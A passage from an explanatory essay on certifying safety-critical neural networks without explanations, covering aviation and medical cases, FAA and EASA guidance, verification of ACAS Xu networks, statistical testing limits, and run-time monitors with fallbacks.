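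Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation instead. The later University of Michigan trial supports them, since heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased networks. However, in a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, which is closer to an assessor's work than to a doctor's.

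Medical regulators already approve unexplained networks. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reports that a substantial proportion of the machine-learning devices cleared or approved by the FDA, the US regulator, used black-box models such as deep networks. The article cautions against requiring explanations for these models, because at present that would mean adding post hoc ones.

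Critics have replied in several ways:

- Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control over these tools.
- *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working knowledge of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians to justify their decisions. The Michigan trial gives only weak support for the claim about accuracy.
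- *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedures require explanations when a system allocates medical resources. This is a good reason to explain a program that decides who gets a scarce treatment, but it has little bearing on a pedestrian detector.

A more serious objection for a safety assessor is that test data can contain the same fault as the training data. For example, the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk, and testing it on more records from the same hospitals would have supported that rating. The researchers found the error because they could read the model.

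The bird-recognition networks that relied on JPEG artefacts support London's position. Their prototypes looked sensible, and the fault appeared only when researchers tested the networks on uncompressed images. Testing can expose a spurious feature if some of the test data lack it, but more testing of the same kind will not help if all the data contain it.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

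The most fully described aviation case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function. It suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the suggestion. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the function was chosen as a low-risk trial. It is at DAL D, the lowest level at which a failure still has some effect on safety.

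Collins and the FAA settled the approach through an Issue Paper, a document that records how an applicant will show compliance when the existing rules don't quite fit. Collins first submitted a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- The network's architecture, its intended use and its operational design domain.
- The training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings.
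- Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The approved Issue Paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. The network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but this did not reduce the assurance required for it.

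Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no saliency maps, attributions or other explanations of the network among the evidence. This is a useful precedent, with some limits. The FAA approved a means of compliance, not a finished product, and one of the three authors works for Collins. The function is also unusually easy to test because engineers can use a conventional algorithm to calculate a reference answer for any input, which they can't do for a photograph of a street.

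The rules for DAL D also make it easier to approve a network without explaining it. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) propose training the network before the software process begins, then treating the trained network as the low-level requirements from which engineers write the code. Nobody can trace the weights to functions, but this does not prevent approval because DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at DAL D. The developer still has to write high-level requirements and test the software against them.

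At DAL C, the objectives for low-level requirements do apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) examines 23 objectives that DAL C adds, for a system that reads airport signs with two dissimilar networks. The developers met 14 of them directly. They covered four objectives on testing the executable code by testing the network model instead, and used the system's architecture to justify the other five. This was a research project, not an approval, but it shows how a second network can replace evidence about the first network's internal workings.

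According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA starts from general guidance, while the FAA starts from particular use cases. EASA has handled its first applications through special conditions based on its Concept Paper, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

The FAA is more interested in the deployed network than in how the developer produced it, and has criticised the draft standard ED-324 for emphasising process. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the deployed system and show that the system meets them. These are precision, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. An applicant can measure all six without explaining the network, although sensitivity is close to what a gradient shows. In its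 roadmap, the FAA also asks that people be able to understand or oversee the system's decisions. Oversight can satisfy this without an explanation, for example when a pilot can ignore an altitude the system suggests.

### Proving properties of the outputs

For a more critical function, a developer may be able to prove what the network will do. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that can advise an aircraft to turn. Engineers calculate in advance a score for each piece of advice in each situation and store the scores in a table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the original tables need hundreds of gigabytes, and even a table reduced by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table.

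These networks have only a few inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance, bearing, relative heading and speed. Engineers can write safety requirements directly in these terms:

for every situation x in X, advice(x) ≠ "clear of conflict"

Here X might be all situations in which another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced the Reluplex verifier and used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Verified explanations also rely on such verifiers, but checking a property doesn't require an explanation. If the verifier finds no violation, the requirement holds for every situation in X, including those nobody tested. If it finds one, the engineer has a specific encounter to investigate. This is useful because, as Cofer (2023) notes, structural coverage can't detect unintended behaviour in a neural network.

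Proving ten properties leaves most of the network's advice unchecked. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise a left turn in many situations where the table would advise a right turn. Like verified explanations, the proofs are also practical only for small networks.

A safety net fills this gap by checking the network against the whole table. Engineers run the network on every entry and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the software looks in this small table of corrections first, and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. In the tests reported in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons and reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The network and its corrections together took up almost 1,000 times less space than the full table for turns, and more than 10 times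 less for climbs and descents.

The strongest technical case for approval without explanation is probably one where engineers have checked the network's advice against the table. An assessor then doesn't need to know why the network advises a hard left turn. Even a poor network would be safe, although it would need more corrections.

The guarantee is also incomplete because the comparison covers only the points in the table, and aircraft encounter situations between those points. An earlier study checked 304,000 continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and with the time to closest approach set to zero. Both studies used reduced versions of the problem, and the full systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations as the tables in the more recent study. Engineers must also establish separately that the table itself is correct.

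Above all, the method needs a complete list of correct answers, which nobody has for pedestrian detection. A verifier also can't prove that SMIRK finds every pedestrian, because nobody can express "the image contains a pedestrian" as a set of pixel values.

### How much testing would be enough?

A developer who can't prove the behaviour can try to measure it. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

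P = e^(−λn)

If the true rate were high, a long period without failures would be unlikely. Setting P to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

| Claimed limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one system running day and night | With 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
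| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A large company could run enough tests to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but not 10⁻⁹, the figure aviation engineers commonly use for catastrophic failures. If one failure occurs during testing, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test hours, so showing a rate of 10⁻⁵ would take about 474,000 hours.

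The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble real operation. Hours driven in clear daylight provide no evidence about how the system performs in rain. It also assumes that someone notices every failure, including each time the detector misses a pedestrian whom the car happens not to hit. If the developer retrains the network, the old hours no longer count directly, because the new version may fail in different situations. Simulation is faster, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road.

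*DEM* (2024) raises a related concern about methods that estimate how likely a network is to misbehave. These methods can show with 99% confidence that the probability is below a chosen threshold, but this may not be enough for aerospace, where large margins of error are usually unacceptable.

Assurance levels are grades of rigour, not failure rates like these. A DAL C component has not necessarily been shown to fail less than once in 100,000 hours, and a developer can't reach DAL A just by flying for 3 billion hours. Test hours can support a claim about the failure rate, but the developer still has to meet the objectives for requirements, reviews and testing.

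### Monitors with a fallback

Developers can reduce how much they must prove about the network by surrounding it with simpler software. A run-time monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs. If a check fails, the system ignores the network and switches to a fallback, such as a conventional program or a human. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this approach among others, and concludes that assurance frameworks and certification processes still need significant advances.

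A monitor is most useful when an output is easier to check than to produce. For example, ordinary code could reject a suggested cruise level above the aircraft's maximum altitude. But a monitor can only catch a detector's failure to detect a pedestrian by finding the pedestrian itself, which may take a second network with much the same weaknesses.

The fallback must also be safe. If the cruise-level function shows nothing, the pilot can choose an altitude without it. But a car that stops abruptly on a motorway whenever its monitor is unsure may cause a collision. In SMIRK, the anomaly detector is the monitor, and the fallback is not to brake. This prevents some ghost braking, but when the detector rejected the construction worker, not braking was more dangerous than braking.

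Monitors also appear to reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a network makes at most one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most 1% of these errors. The combined rate is

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

By the rule above, 3,000 failure-free hours would support the first figure, and catching 300 errors out of 300 would support the second. If the network makes one error in 1,000 hours, collecting 300 natural errors would take about 300,000 hours, as long as the testing this approach would replace. The developer saves time only by provoking errors, for instance with difficult images, and must then show that the provoked errors resemble those that occur in service.

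The 1% also has to hold for the situations in which the network actually fails. If a tenth of its errors occur in fog, where the monitor misses half of them, the overall miss rate becomes

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

and the combined failure rate is almost six times as high as claimed. The developer therefore needs evidence that the network and the monitor don't fail for the same reason. Testing both in fog would reveal this problem, provided that someone had thought of fog.

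### EASA's allowance for unexplained networks

EASA's Concept Paper includes a section on AI safety risk mitigation, which addresses the risk that remains when an applicant can't explain the network well enough. Under SRM-01, the applicant first plans all the other activities, then decides whether they sufficiently cover the explainability and learning assurance objectives or whether the system needs another layer of protection. The applicant should consider any in-service experience, how critical the component is and how much authority it has. More critical and more autonomous components are more likely to need the extra layer.

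Under SRM-02, the applicant then provides this protection. EASA's main example is a monitor that checks the component's output, deactivates the system if necessary and switches to a traditional backup. EASA also suggests letting users switch the function off if wrong outputs are distracting them. The applicant should include the protection in the safety assessment and, where necessary, show that it is sufficiently independent of the network. Looking further ahead, EASA mentions licensing an AI-based agent.

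EASA thus allows a conventional backup to make up for an incomplete explanation. The backup can compensate for partial coverage of the objectives, but an applicant should not treat it as permission to skip them. It also can't compensate for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics assessment.

EASA wants the protection to be proportionate to the "residual risk/unknown", but this is hard to judge. The number of objectives an applicant has only partly met doesn't show how dangerous the unexplained behaviour might be, and the applicant may know least about this when the explanation is weakest. A cautious assessor would assume that the network can produce any output at any time and ask whether the backup would still prevent an accident. If the backup would, the explanation hardly matters for safety.

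### How criticality and autonomy affect the case

| Component | What can replace an explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level advice, DAL D | Comparison with the conventional algorithm, and a pilot who can ignore the advice | Whether pilots notice poor advice |
| Collision avoidance with a complete table | A check of every table entry, with stored corrections | Situations between the entries, and errors in the table |
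| Runway-sign reader, DAL C | Tests, and a second, dissimilar network | Errors that both networks make |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Tests, and a monitor | Conditions missing from the tests, and pedestrians that both network and monitor miss |

The case for approving a network without explaining it is strongest at DAL D, where the consequences of an error are limited, the software rules don't require traces into the network, and a few thousand hours of testing can give an assessor useful evidence. At DAL C, the case depends more on the architecture, since a monitor or second network has to make up for objectives the developer can't meet directly. At DAL A and B, where EASA does not yet accept deep-learning components, testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates the system may need. Small networks with a complete specification might be an exception, because engineers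 can check them exhaustively.

Autonomy weakens the case in a different way. When a system only gives advice, the developer can rely on a person to reject bad advice, but only if that person can realistically do so. A pilot can compare a suggested altitude with the flight plan, whereas many clinicians in the Michigan trial followed a biased network even though they had the patient's details in front of them. The 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* makes a similar distinction, finding the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not those against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

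At EASA's Level 2, the system can act before the person has judged its decision, so the person needs enough time to override it. At Level 3B, nobody is there to override it, so the developer has to rely on an automatic fallback. A drone over open water might be able to simply climb away from other traffic. For a driverless car in a busy street, stopping, steering and carrying on can all be dangerous, and choosing between them requires the same perception that may have just failed.
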